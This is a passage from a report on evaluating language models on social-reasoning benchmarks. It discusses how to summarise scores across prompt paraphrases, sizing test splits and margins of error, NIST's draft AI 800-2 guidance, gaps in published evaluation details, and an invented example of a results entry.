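| Scores under the five prompts | 90, 88, 86, 84, 42 | 82, 81, 80, 79, 78 | – |
| Mean | 78% | 80% | B |
| Median | 86% | 80% | A |
| Worst prompt | 42% | 78% | B |
| Best prompt | 90% | 82% | A |
| Questions right under all five prompts | 41% | 33% | A |

Model B's overall score barely changes from prompt to prompt, but it gets different questions right under each one. Its 33% is what we would expect if its errors were independent across prompts. Model A usually gets the same questions right but does very badly under one prompt.

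The mean suits a service whose users word their requests in many ways, if the prompts are a fair sample of those requests. The median describes a typical prompt but hides a rare failure like Model A's. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends choosing the statistic to suit the purpose, such as the mean for typical performance and the worst case for assessing risk. The score on the best prompt shows what a model can do with careful prompting.

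The best and worst scores each depend on a single prompt, so quantiles are often better when there are many prompts. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 5% quantile to estimate what users who know little about prompting could achieve, and the 95% quantile for experts.

Full-set scoring, as in FANToM, gives credit only when a model answers every version of a question correctly. It suits tests of whether a model can be relied on for a particular question. The score falls as versions are added, so reports should state how many were used. Wrong answer keys also lower this score more than they lower average accuracy across versions. If 4% of the keys are wrong and the errors are independent, even a perfect model would get full credit on only 82% of sets of five.

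### Tuned prompts and odd paraphrases

When a developer deploys a product with one carefully tuned prompt, an evaluator judging that product should test that prompt, and the model's performance under other prompts largely doesn't matter. But the developer controls only the instructions, and users will still describe their situations in different words. The tuned prompt may also stop being the best choice when the developer changes models, since Maia Polo and colleagues found little agreement between models on which prompts worked best.

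As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result, so that questions used for tuning don't count toward the final score. Scoring fewer items makes the result less precise. With only 20% of SimpleToM's 1,147 stories, the margin of error on a score of 80% would grow from 2.3 to 5.2 percentage points. All versions of a story also need to stay on the same side of the split so that tuning doesn't use near copies of test questions.

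It is better to decide which paraphrases to include before seeing the scores, because an evaluator who removes some afterwards can pick whichever ones lower a favoured model's score. This includes having people check that the paraphrases mean the same thing, since one that changes the meaning tests a different question. A prompt that no user would write is weak evidence about everyday use, so it is better to report deliberately strange ones separately as a stress test. PromptEval can't help decide which prompts to include, because it only estimates scores for the prompts it is given.

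### NIST's draft guidance

In January 2026 NIST published an initial draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises the main recommendations as being that evaluators should document what they want to measure and whether the benchmark measures it directly, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

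The NIST AI 800-2 draft also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the format of the prompt, as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft discusses sensitivity analyses, suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on the best or worst case.

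The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further and recommend reporting how results vary across repeated runs and reworded inputs. In over 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, they had found that AI agents often handled real technical faults but could fail when somebody reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The Network still linked to the initial draft in its July guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November, announces a draft on a different subject.

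### What researchers and developers report now

Social-reasoning papers differ in how much of the spread they report. Gu and colleagues gave intervals for each type of question in SimpleToM and tried several personas, and Bawatneh and colleagues repeated part of OmniToM with another judge. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 difficult questions, and reports accuracy for six kinds of mental state and communication. This breakdown is useful, but the table gives only one figure for each model and type, with no interval or spread over prompts.

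Confidence intervals would matter for this benchmark because Wu and colleagues used 700 of the questions for training and kept 100 for testing. A score of 60% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points. If the six types are equally common, each has about 17 test questions, and the same score on one type has a margin of about 23 points.

Developers' reports often omit even basic settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where both a developer and an outside organisation reported a result, the outside reports included 16.6% of these details and the developers' reports included 0.0%.

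These figures describe records in a shared database, so some of the missing details may be in the original documents. They also don't show how many developers' system cards, the documents published alongside new models, give a spread over prompts. But a spread is hard to interpret without the settings, and outsiders seldom report results of their own. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

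### A model results entry

A useful entry for a social-reasoning test can fit in two short tables. This invented example compares two models on 400 stories, each with three questions, under ten prompts. The ranges run from the worst prompt to the best.

| Question type | Model A, mean (range) | Model B, mean (range) | A minus B, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 96% (94–97) | 95% (92–97) | +1 (−1 to +3) |
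| Behaviour | 78% (73–82) | 70% (66–75) | +8 (+3 to +13) |
| Judgement | 55% (41–66) | 61% (55–65) | −6 (−13 to +1) |
| Average, equal weights | 76% (71–80) | 75% (72–78) | +1 (−2 to +4) |

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stories | Version 1.0; four belief structures in each of ten everyday situations, ten stories per combination |
| Models | Exact version names; temperature 1; medium reasoning effort; one answer per question and prompt |
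| Prompts | Ten, fixed before testing; no tuning on these stories |
| Right under all ten prompts | A 58%, B 61% of questions |
| Intervals | Paired by question; cover the choice of both stories and prompts |
| Scorer | Fixed rule for the chosen option, with a named judge model for unclear answers; matched people on 196 of 200 answers |
| Answer key | Three readers per story; 14 stories replaced before testing |
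| Date of test | 1–3 December 2026 |

The rows show that Model A is better at predicting behaviour, although the averages would suggest that the models are equally good. Model B's lead on judgement could be due to chance, largely because Model A's score there depends so much on the prompt. The entry requires 12,000 answers from each model. Publishing them would let readers recalculate the average for whichever mix of questions matters to them.
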